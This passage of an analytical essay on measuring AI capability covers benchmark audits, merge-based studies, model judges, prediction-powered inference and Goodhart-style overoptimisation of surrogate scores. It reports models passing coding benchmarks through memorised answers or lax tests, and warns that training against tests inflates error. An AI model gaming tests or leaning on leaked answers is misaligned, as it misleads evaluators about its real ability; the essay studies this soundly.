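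- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct patch that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description had not requested. For example, one original fix solved three problems at once. The benchmark describes only one of them but tests all three.
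- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The two findings are compatible. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model could not reliably solve, and faulty tests are one reason a strong model fails. METR's failing patches came from a mixture of older models, whose failures were probably more often due to wrong patches.

The audit also found an error in the opposite direction. The problems and their solutions are public, and AI developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three other models had retained about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a project's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not clearly specify.

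Faulty tests and memorised answers make each other worse. The audit found faults in 82 problems (about 16% of the benchmark). If nobody could solve these from the description alone, a system that hadn't seen the answers could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. To score above 83.6%, a system would have to know what the hidden tests required. Further gains would then reflect exposure to the answers instead of skill, which is why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

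OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. The top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then examined separately. The agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4%), and the engineers classed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

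Models must have passed some of the broken tasks, because if 30% of the benchmark were impossible, scores could not exceed about 70%, well below the 80.3% score. In some tasks the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Models may also have met unstated requirements by guessing correctly or through memorization.

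Overly strict tests lower a model's score and lax tests raise it, so an evaluator who knows only that 30% of tasks are broken can't tell whether a score of 80% is too high or too low. The net effect may also differ between models.

### A merge is a surrogate too

METR asked maintainers what they would do. Counting what developers actually merge seems closer to measuring golden utility. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses this approach to study what happened when a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, starting on 12 June 2026. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro.

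Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua took the change in the first group's results and subtracted the change in the second group's over the same days, to cancel out events that affected everyone. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

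Hua also looked at developers who switched to a newer model at one of five ordinary upgrades. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). In a similar comparison over six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not (−4.9% to +10.2%).

The title claims more than these results support. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only 7.3 points. The interval extends to 4.3 points, more than half of that maximum. After access returned, only 26.9% of the developers' pull requests named Fable 5, which dilutes any effect further. The weekly count has no such ceiling and makes a gain of much more than 10% in the first week unlikely, but it weights trivial and difficult changes equally.

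The merges were not independent judgements either. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. They typically merged their own code within half an hour, which is different from a maintainer deciding whether to accept a stranger's work. The study shows that a large difference in benchmark scores need not produce a visible difference in merges, but it can't determine which of the two measures failed to reflect what the better model did.

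Even an independent merge can be a mistake. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tests 30 merged patches that AI agents had written to make software run faster. Eighteen improved performance, while nine brought no significant gain or made it worse. Twenty-eight of the patches came with tests, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the patch worked. Anyone who used these merges to validate a model judge would have counted approval of the nine unsuccessful patches as correct.

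One response is to make the surrogate measure more of what the maintainer cares about. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark from the company Cognition that grades patches with hidden tests and maintainer-written criteria. The criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. They address most of the reasons METR's maintainers rejected patches, but the firm would still have to compare the scores with its own maintainer's decisions.

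### Models alone and people using them

In one example from medicine, the surrogate measured the model correctly but measured the wrong thing. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered randomised study of nearly 1,300 members of the public. Each participant read medical scenarios, then said what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever source they liked.

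Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so only about a third of the time, no better than those who used other sources. The models alone chose the right course of action about 56% of the time on average, compared with at most about 44% for people using them.

Participants often left out details that the models needed, and did not always adopt a correct suggestion. These were bigger obstacles than gaps in the models' knowledge. A medical exam can't reveal either problem, because its questions include all the relevant facts and its score depends only on the model's answer.

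Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, with language models playing the participants. This put a conversation back into the test, but the simulations did not predict the failures of real participants, which is direct evidence for the earlier worry about simulated users.

All three models date from 2024, and a newer model might ask better questions. Training can also change how well people use a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a newer randomised trial with 68 medical students, almost all of whom had used language models before. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did.

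The trials differ in their participants, cases and models, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most. But a medical student knows which findings to report and can recognise a sensible diagnosis, and a member of the public may not be able to do either. The same model, with the same score, can therefore be very useful to one group and nearly useless to another.

The firm would face this problem if it wanted to know how well its engineers work with the AI system. If the system worked unaided, testing it alone would still be right, provided the test reports were as incomplete as those from real customers.

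### Professional work

GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, applies blind expert comparison to 44 occupations. Experienced professionals write tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering plan. They write the tasks privately, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. Other experts in the same occupation then compare an AI system's result with a professional's without knowing which is which.

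OpenAI also built an automated grader to make these comparisons cheaply. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader was therefore almost as good as a second expert at predicting a single expert's verdict. Matching a second expert is a fairly low standard, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader favours AI or human work when it disagrees with the experts.

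When OpenAI released GDPval, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. The results were very different on the Remote Labor Index, released a month later, where the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI had collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including work in architecture, video and game design. They gave agents the original brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

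Both figures are from late 2025 and are weak evidence about current systems. They are useful together because the models were of the same generation. Much of the difference comes from the tasks, since the freelance projects were longer and involved a lot of visual and multimedia work. A client also needs every part of a project to be usable, while an expert comparing two documents can prefer one that still has faults. Neither figure could substitute for the other, although people might describe both as measuring AI performance on professional work.

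A more recent comparison with human work has a different weakness: the human answers were graded partly against points chosen by the people who wrote them. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 business experts to write 413 questions about decisions in European companies. Two experts graded each answer blind, scoring five qualities from 1 to 5 and checking for points that the question's writer expected. An answer solved the question if its scores averaged at least 3 and it included at least 60% of the expected points. Claude Fable 5 did best of the six models, solving 56.9% of the questions. The question writers also answered 33 of the questions themselves, and solved 92.4% of those.

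That difference probably exaggerates the capability gap. Question writers had to revise each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist. This removed questions that were easy for AI but not those that were easy for people. The people who wrote the checklists also wrote the human answers, which unsurprisingly met 94.9% of the points.

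The experts' preferences are better evidence, because the experts ranked whole answers without knowing who wrote them. They put the human answer first on 74% of the 33 questions. These preferences don't depend directly on the checklist, although the same experts had just used it to grade the answers.

### When a surrogate ranked systems correctly

Arnal and colleagues also had a model judge, DeepSeek V4-Pro, grade the AI answers with the same rubric and checklist. The averages for the six models were:

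| Model | Rubric: experts | Rubric: judge | Checklist: experts | Checklist: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts on both measures. Six models can be ordered in 720 ways, so this is very unlikely to be luck. But the judge exaggerated the differences between models. The best and worst models were 1.10 rubric points apart in the experts' grading and 1.82 in the judge's. On the checklist, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 3.5 percentage points in the experts' grading and 9.9 in the judge's.

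A company choosing a model could have relied on this judge and saved most of the more than 4,000 hours the experts spent, but an evaluator using it to measure how far one model was ahead of another would have got a seriously wrong answer. The comparison doesn't cover the human answers, so it provides no evidence about whether the judge would score people's work fairly.

The experts often disagreed on individual questions. Arnal and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The τ was 0.34 between two experts' preference rankings and 0.47 between the judge's and a single expert's. If ties are ignored, two experts put a given pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time, and the judge and an expert did so about 74% of the time.

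Arnal and colleagues dismiss the judge's higher agreement as an artefact of its more extreme scores. This isn't convincing, because Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching a scale doesn't change. More likely, the judge's rankings contain less random variation than one expert's. Arnal and colleagues are right, though, that a judge with a single consistent opinion cannot show how widely experts differ.

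Older automatic measures did much worse. BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, barely separated the models on 32 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first on BLEU and tied with Fable 5 on ROUGE.

Benchmark scores can also predict what people prefer in conversation. In a 2025 study, Schaeffer and colleagues compared 160 benchmarks with human ratings of four Llama 2 chat models in more than 11,000 short exchanges. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most of the human ratings, but some ratings, including those for dishonesty and safety under adversarial questioning, correlated negatively with the benchmarks. The four models were different sizes of the same design, and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so high correlations were more likely than they would be among similar models from competing developers.

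### Features that made the surrogates mislead

Surrogates overrated AI systems when the test supplied something that people have to supply in real use. The medical scenarios contained the facts that patients failed to mention. Precisely specified software tasks also supply what a user would otherwise have to provide. In a podcast by Epoch AI, the engineer Tom Adamczewski describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI system has to reproduce an existing program exactly. The system can read the documentation and run the program any number of times, but can't see the source code. The best systems rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guesses would take an unaided engineer several weeks.

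Adamczewski attributes part of this success to the system always having information about how much work remains, which a customer's bug report rarely provides. MirrorCode may be an excellent surrogate for the firm's precisely specified work, but its scores may still overstate how well the same system handles vague requests.

Surrogate scores were also too high when good work had to meet requirements that nobody had tested. The maintainers wanted code that fitted their project, and users wanted software that actually ran faster. A system can pass the tests without meeting either requirement, particularly when it gets no feedback from maintainers or users.

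Surrogates underrated AI capability when a task had many good answers but the checker accepted only some of them, as with the hidden function name. Loosening the checker can cause the opposite error, because a looser checker may accept incomplete work, as it did in parts of SWE-bench Pro. Tasks whose descriptions omit many details are prone to both errors.

The successful rankings were made under easier conditions than the firm faces. Evaluators averaged over hundreds or thousands of answers and compared AI systems that differed widely in skill. The firm wants to compare an AI system with engineers who may be almost equally good, on bug reports that omit many details. It should therefore expect less from the same surrogates, and have the maintainer review more of the repairs where the report is vague or where several very different solutions would work.

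## Calculating and correcting the error in a measured gap

If the maintainers review enough repairs, the firm can estimate how far its surrogate has shifted the measured capability gap and subtract that shift. It first has to separate the surrogate's error from two other errors.

### Three sources of error

A measured gap can be wrong because the firm scored only a limited number of repairs. It can also be wrong because the bugs on the firm's list differ from those it usually faces, or because the surrogate scored repairs too high or too low. Let L stand for the kind of bugs on the list and W for the firm's real work. G_U is a gap in average golden utility, and G_Û is the gap in average surrogate scores that the firm would find with unlimited repairs. Then

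measured gap − true gap
= [measured gap − G_Û(L)] (sampling error)
+ [G_Û(L) − G_U(L)] (surrogate error)
+ [G_U(L) − G_U(W)] (unrepresentative tasks).

Scoring more repairs of the same kind shrinks only the sampling error, so the error from unrepresentative tasks needs a different remedy. Suppose the AI system leads the engineers by 10 points on shallow faults and trails by 20 on deep ones. If 70% of the faults on the list are shallow, the AI system leads by 1 point on the list. If only 40% of the firm's real faults are shallow, it trails by 8 points on real faults.

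The firm can correct this by giving each shallow fault a weight of 0.4/0.7 and each deep one a weight of 0.6/0.3. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a reweighting in its estimator. Reweighting assumes that faults of one type on the list resemble faults of that type in real use, and it can't help if the list contains no deep faults. It also increases the sampling error, because the result now depends heavily on a few deep faults. With these weights, 100 repairs are about as informative as 70 unweighted ones.

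### When surrogate errors cancel

Write e_A for the average of Û − U over the AI system's outputs and e_H for the same average over the humans' outputs. The average surrogate scores are then U(A) + e_A and U(H) + e_H, and subtracting the true gap from the measured one leaves

[Û(A) − Û(H)] − [U(A) − U(H)] = e_A − e_H.

The surrogate error in the gap is therefore the AI system's mean error minus the humans', which is the differential error. Equal errors cancel, but a surrogate that overrates the AI system by 3 points and underrates the humans by 3 gets the gap wrong by 6. (A capability–capacity gap has four mean errors, because estimates of capacity have errors too.)

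An evaluator who doesn't know the two mean errors may still know a limit on them. If the surrogate's score for an output is never off by more than ε, each mean error lies between −ε and ε, so the gap is wrong by at most 2ε. The error reaches 2ε only if the surrogate scores every output of one party ε too high and every output of the other ε too low. Apart from sampling error, a party with a measured lead larger than 2ε is truly ahead.

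For pass-or-fail scores this bound is useless, because a single wrong verdict makes ε as large as the whole scale. The share of wrong verdicts gives a better bound. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the trusted labels at a rate r, its mean error can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. An evaluator can therefore be sure which of two systems is better only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 10 percentage points at 95% agreement. The best AI systems often differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that ranking them would require more than 99% agreement for every system.

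These are worst cases, and how bad a real surrogate is depends on whether its errors affect all models equally. Dorner and colleagues give an example of each extreme. In a simulation with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used a judge that chose the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly, because its random mistakes lowered every model's score by about the same proportion.

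At the other extreme, a much more accurate judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Two stronger models also answer those 80 correctly, and of the remaining 20, the first model gets 10 right and the second gets all 20. The judge marks an answer correct only when it matches its own, so the first model scores 90 and the perfect one scores 80. A judge could reverse a capability gap in the same way if it shares the mistakes of the party that is behind.

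### A lead that becomes a deficit

For the rest of the calculations, treat the maintainers' verdict as the target, so that a good repair is simply one they accept. Suppose the AI system and the engineers work on the firm's list with these results:

| | AI system | Engineers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs that pass the tests | 80% | 70% | +10 |
| Passing repairs that maintainers accept | 60% | 90% | |
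| Failing repairs that maintainers accept | 5% | 10% | |
| All repairs that maintainers accept | 49% | 66% | −17 |
| Mean error of the tests (points) | +31 | +4 | +27 |

The overall acceptance rates are 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.49 for the AI system and 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66 for the engineers. The tests overrate the AI system by 31 points and the engineers by 4, a differential error of 27 points. Subtracting this error from the AI system's measured 10-point lead gives a 17-point deficit. These figures are invented, but the tests in METR's study of SWE-bench Verified erred in the same direction among patches that passed.

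Testing more repairs would not have revealed the problem. With 1,100 repairs from each party, the gap in pass rates has a standard error of only 1.8 points, so the firm would be very confident in a lead that doesn't exist. The firm could have seen some sign of the problem in the agreement rates. The test results match the maintainers' judgments on 67% of the AI system's repairs and 90% of the engineers', so the measured gap could be wrong by up to 33 + 10 = 43 points.

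The maintainers also have to review the AI system's repairs. If the firm had reviewed only the engineers' work, it would have found an error of 4 points. Subtracting that from both pass rates gives 76% and 66%, which leaves the false 10-point lead unchanged.

### Prediction-powered inference

The firm can test everything, but the maintainers only have time to review some of it. Prediction-powered inference combines a small trusted sample with many surrogate scores. The name dates from 2023, but Dorner and colleagues note that Chaganty and others proposed an essentially equivalent method in 2018 to correct automatic measures of text quality such as BLEU. With the measures available then, the method made human ratings only about 10% more efficient.

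Suppose the maintainers review 100 of the AI system's repairs, chosen at random, and the firm runs its tests on these and on 1,000 more. The basic method has three steps:

1. Average the surrogate scores of the repairs that nobody reviewed. Of the 1,000, 800 pass, so the average is 80%.
2. Calculate the surrogate's mean error on the trusted sample. Of the 100 reviewed repairs, 84 pass and the maintainers accept 52, so the tests overrate them by 32 points.
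3. Subtract the mean error from the average. The estimated acceptance rate is 80 − 32 = 48%.

With T for the trusted verdict, n for the number of reviewed repairs and N for the number of others, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ Û + (1/n) Σ (T − Û),

where the first sum covers the unreviewed repairs and the second the reviewed ones. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the firm repeated the whole procedure many times. This holds however bad the surrogate is, because its average score enters once with a plus and once with a minus.

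An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The variance of this one is

Var(Û)/N + Var(T − Û)/n = 0.16/1,000 + 0.234/100 ≈ 0.0025,

which corresponds to a standard error of 5 points. If the firm ignored the tests and simply used the 52% acceptance rate from the 100 reviews, the variance would be 0.25/100, or 0.0025 again. In this example, the 1,000 extra test results have gained the firm nothing.

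The basic method gives the tests too much weight. By chance, the trusted sample had a pass rate of 84% instead of 80%, so its repairs were probably slightly better than usual. The method corrects for this by lowering the acceptance rate by 4 points, as if each extra pass meant one extra acceptance. But passing the tests raises a repair's chance of acceptance only from 5% to 60%, so 4 extra passes per 100 repairs should produce about 2.2 extra acceptances.

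An improved version of the method lets the evaluator choose a weight λ:

estimate = T̄ₙ − λ(Ûₙ − Û_N),

where T̄ₙ is the acceptance rate in the trusted sample, and Ûₙ and Û_N are the average surrogate scores of the reviewed and unreviewed repairs. With λ = 0 the firm ignores the tests, and with λ = 1 it gets the basic method. The weight with the lowest variance is

λ* = Cov(T, Û) / [(1 + n/N) Var(Û)] = 0.088 / (1.1 × 0.16) = 0.5.

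This is slightly below 0.55 because the pass rate of the 1,000 other repairs is also an estimate. The improved estimate is 52 − 0.5 × 4 = 50%. Its variance is 0.00206, so the standard error falls from 5.0 to 4.5 points. The 100 reviews combined with the tests are as precise as about 121 reviews alone.

How much the firm gains depends on the squared correlation ρ² between the tests and the maintainers' verdicts:

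gain = 1 / [1 − ρ²N/(N + n)].

For the AI system's repairs, ρ² is about 0.19, so even unlimited testing would raise the gain only to 1/(1 − 0.19), making the 100 reviews as informative as about 124 reviews alone. The tests are more informative about the engineers' repairs, where ρ² is about 0.60. For those repairs, 100 reviews combined with 1,000 further test results are as informative as about 220 reviews alone.

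The firm has to estimate λ* from the reviewed repairs, which adds some uncertainty when there are few of them. If we ignore that uncertainty and assume the samples from the two parties are independent, the corrected gap has a standard error of 5.6 points, compared with 6.9 from the reviews alone. An estimate of −17 would then have a 95% interval from about −28 to −6, which is precise enough to show that the AI system is behind, but not by how much.

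In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) reports similar gains with real data when estimating what share of a product search's top four results were relevant. Adding 60,000 judgements by Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human-labelled examples reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as adding 18 more human-labelled examples would have. The judgements cost $946, but 3,000 would have reduced the error almost as much, so most of that money was wasted. The cheaper Claude 3 Haiku reduced the standard error to 3.86 for $79.

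Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a live search system, with 100 human labels and 8,400 model judgements. A later experiment with real customers confirmed the ranking, and the best version increased daily sales by about 4%. The uncorrected judgements had not distinguished the three versions, probably because the judge accepted so many irrelevant results that the differences between their scores shrank. Divekar instead attributes this to a bias that inflated all the scores similarly, but an equal bias would have left the differences unchanged.

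### The limit on what a judge can add

A surrogate that tracked the maintainers' verdicts more closely than the tests do would save more reviews. One candidate is a strong AI model acting as judge. However, Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed, however many judgements it makes. An evaluator who would need 400 reviews without the judge still needs at least 200 with it.

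The judge is "no better" than the evaluated model if it agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gets its own answers right. Comparing these two rates makes sense only if judging the task is about as hard as doing it. The proof also assumes that every score is either right or wrong, that the evaluator chooses the trusted sample at random, and that the correction is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the tasks.

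To see why the limit is so low, suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes 10 mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers, and all its mistakes are rejections of right ones. It then rejects 20 answers, and a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. The squared correlation is 0.44 and the gain is 1.8, which approaches 2 only as both the model and the judge approach perfection.

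The firm's AI system does not meet the condition, since the tests agree with the maintainers on 67% of its repairs and the maintainers accept only 49%. Another theorem by Dorner and colleagues still applies. For right-or-wrong scores and a random trusted sample, no unbiased method that uses only the scores can have a gain above 1/(1 − ρ²). This limit gives the ceiling of 124 for the AI system's repairs. For the engineers' repairs, 100 reviews could be worth up to 249, so a surrogate can more than double the value of the reviews when it is more accurate than the people it evaluates.

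The limit rises slowly as the judge improves. If the judge makes at least half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the gain is at most fourfold. A tenfold gain would require a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. Such a judge is realistic when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, but the newest AI systems are often better than every available judge.

Measured gains were mostly below the limit. Dorner and colleagues tried several judges on MMLU and used GPT-4 to judge answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks. The best possible gain stayed below 2 except when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using probabilities from the judge instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain a little, but it still stayed below 2 for models about as strong as the judge. Those models are out of date, but the theorem applies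 equally to current ones because it depends only on how the judge compares with the evaluated model.

A high agreement rate does not guarantee any gain. If 95% of answers are good and a judge rejects 5% of them at random, it agrees with the trusted labels 90.5% of the time and has a mean error of zero. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good, so the firm would need just as many trusted reviews as without the judge. The firm should calculate the squared correlation from its own trusted sample before paying for thousands of judgements.

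### Comparing repairs of the same bug

Because the AI system and the engineers worked through the same list, the firm could have the maintainers review both repairs of each sampled bug and estimate the gap directly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference to such pairs. The calculation stays the same, except that T becomes the difference between the two trusted scores and Û the difference between the two surrogate scores.

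Pairing helps when bugs that are hard for one party are usually hard for the other. If the maintainers' verdicts on the two repairs have a correlation of 0.3, reviewing 100 pairs gives a standard error of 5.8 points for the gap, compared with 6.9 for independent samples. Pairing alone would reduce the standard error almost as much as the 2,000 extra test results would, and the firm could still add the tests afterwards.

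Whether pairing helps depends on how the four scores vary together. Gao and colleagues found pairing generally more efficient on six datasets from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. They also provide a test for small samples, where the usual normal approximation may fail, but this test requires the differences to have a symmetric distribution.

When surrogate scores are plentiful, the share of human judgements saved equals the squared correlation between the trusted differences and the surrogate differences. If that share is 0.4, 60 reviewed pairs are as informative as 100 would be without the surrogate. Gao and colleagues average this share over all pairs of systems to decide which automatic measure to use. Even a measure that tends to fall when human ratings rise can save judgements, because the best weight is then negative and reverses the measure's direction.

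Estimating each gap directly can produce inconsistent rankings when more than two systems are compared. Dorner and colleagues point out that the best weights can differ from one comparison to the next, so the results might put system A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. If the firm needs a consistent ranking, it can use the same weights for every comparison.

### Combining several surrogates

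Two surrogates together can predict the maintainers' verdicts better than either alone, particularly if they measure different things. The firm might have its tests, a strong model judge and a cheap model judge, but running all three on every repair may be wasteful. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate which surrogates to run on which outputs, and how often, to get the most precise estimate within a budget.

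In one possible chain, the maintainers review 100 repairs to correct the strong judge's scores on 1,000, and those scores are used to correct the cheap judge's scores on 20,000. The method compares this chain with other ways of spending the same money. In experiments by Cowen-Breen and colleagues, it relied mainly on cheap judges with small budgets and used more expensive ones as the budget grew. To choose well, an evaluator has to know how the scores vary together. Estimating this takes an initial sample or data from an earlier evaluation, and a poor estimate wastes part of the budget.

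Zhang and colleagues' method also combines several signals, but weights them separately for each type of task. This suits a firm whose tests provide a lot of information about shallow faults but very little about deep ones, because a single weight would be too low for shallow faults and too high for deep ones. For each type, the method compares the average signal among the reviewed repairs with the average among all repairs. A signal that is always too high raises both averages, so it does not distort the estimate.

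Zhang and colleagues report efficiency gains between 2.73 and 11.03 on eight benchmarks, far more than Dorner and colleagues found with single judges. By their formula, a gain above 2 requires signals that explain more than half of the variation in correctness, and a gain of 11 requires more than 90%. Signals this good are plausible on benchmarks such as school mathematics and multiple-choice science, because a modern judge can answer many of the questions itself. The firm shouldn't expect similar gains for repairs whose faults appear only after months of use.

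### Limiting the judge's error rates

Another way to correct the pass rate y is to use the rates at which the tests pass acceptable repairs (TPR) and unacceptable ones (FPR). Rearranging the earlier formula for y gives the true share of acceptable repairs:

x = (y − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing. For the AI system's repairs, TPR is 98% and FPR is 63%, so x = (0.80 − 0.63)/(0.98 − 0.63), or 49%.

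The correction is sensitive to estimation errors because its denominator is small. About 51 of the 100 reviewed repairs are unacceptable, so the estimate of FPR has a standard error of 7 percentage points. If the firm estimated the FPR at 70% and everything else correctly, the corrected acceptance rate would be 36% instead of 49%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by restricting the two error rates to plausible intervals calculated from the trusted sample. The method looks for the acceptance rate and the error rates within those intervals that best fit all the data together. With 32 passes among 51 unacceptable repairs, the interval for FPR would run from about 55% to 70%. The intervals narrow as the firm reviews more repairs.

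Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals by default, so the true rate will fall outside the interval roughly one time in four. In those cases the restriction pulls the estimate away from the truth. They accept this bias because the restriction also reduces variance. On their data, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that treat all outputs alike, roughly the same improvement as 10% more reviews would give. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few trusted labels.

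The method's bias can add a new differential error to a measured capability gap if the intervals raise the AI system's estimate and lower the engineers'. The method is probably worth using when the firm has a few dozen reviews for each party. With several hundred, the unbiased methods are safer and nearly as precise.

### Deciding how many repairs to review

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and a trusted one. In the simplest version, the evaluator gives the cheap ratings full weight and sends a fixed share of outputs, chosen at random, to the trusted rater. The cheap rater is worth using only if its mean squared error is clearly smaller than the variance of the trusted scores.

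For the AI system's repairs, the tests have a mean squared error of 0.33 and the maintainers' verdicts have a variance of 0.25, so the firm should spend its whole budget on reviews. For the engineers' repairs, the figures are 0.10 and 0.22. If a test run costs a hundredth of a review, the best plan is to test all the repairs it samples and review about 9% of them. The firm would thus use the same tests quite differently for the two parties. (With the lower weight of 0.5, the tests do help a little on the AI system's repairs, as the earlier calculation showed.)

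The firm can do better still by reviewing more of the repairs that the tests are likely to misjudge. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the chance of a review should be proportional to the typical size of the surrogate's error, up to 100%. If the tests' typical error is three times as large for vague bug reports as for precise ones, a repair of a vaguely reported bug should be three times as likely to be reviewed.

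The firm then has to weight the results to undo the uneven sampling. If it reviews half of the repairs for vague reports and a tenth of the others, each error it finds counts twice in the first group and ten times in the second. Without these weights, the repairs for vague reports would dominate the estimate of the tests' mean error. In practice, it is hard to predict where the tests will fail before the firm has reviewed many repairs. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this cold start as a challenge for their method too.

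### Error in the trusted judgement

All these methods estimate what the maintainers would have said if they had reviewed every repair, so they don't correct errors in the maintainers' judgement. Suppose the maintainers accept 8 points more of the AI system's repairs than they should, because the code looks tidy, and 2 points more of the engineers'. The true gap is then −23 points, but every correction described here would give about −17. Reviewing thousands more repairs would narrow the interval around −17 until it excluded −23.

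The 2ε bound also applies to the maintainers' verdicts. If their mean error is at most δ for each party, the true gap lies within 2δ of the gap in their verdicts. If we ignore sampling error, the AI system is certainly behind when δ is less than 8.5 points. To allow for sampling error, the firm can use the upper end of the 95% interval, −6, and it can then be reasonably confident that the system is behind only if δ is less than 3 points. The firm can roughly estimate δ by checking the maintainers, for example with planted faults.

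The choice of target also limits what the corrected gap means. In an acceptance rate, a repair that prevents customers from losing data counts the same as one that corrects a spelling mistake. A deficit of 17 points therefore does not measure how much less the AI system's work is worth. To measure that, the maintainers would have to score the value of each repair, and those scores would probably contain larger errors than a decision to accept or reject.

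A correction also applies only to repairs like those in the trusted sample, so a new product or AI system requires a new sample. This is especially important if the firm trains the system to pass the tests, because the training can increase the error that the firm measured.

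## How optimising a surrogate increases its error

The tests overrated the firm's AI system by 31 points. That figure, like the error bounds for a fixed system, describes the repairs the system was writing when the maintainers reviewed them. If the firm then keeps only the highest-scoring repairs, or trains the system to score higher, the figure no longer applies, because more of the repairs pass the tests, including more that pass for bad reasons.

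This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the worst case, called overoptimisation, golden utility starts to fall. But the surrogate's error starts growing long before that, even if the surrogate was initially right on average.

### Choosing the highest score also selects error

Suppose the AI system can write many different repairs for the same bug. Their true worth is normally distributed, with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. The surrogate's error is independent of true worth and also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The firm has the system write n repairs and keeps the one with the highest surrogate score.

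| Repairs written (n) | Expected score of the chosen repair | Its expected true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 |

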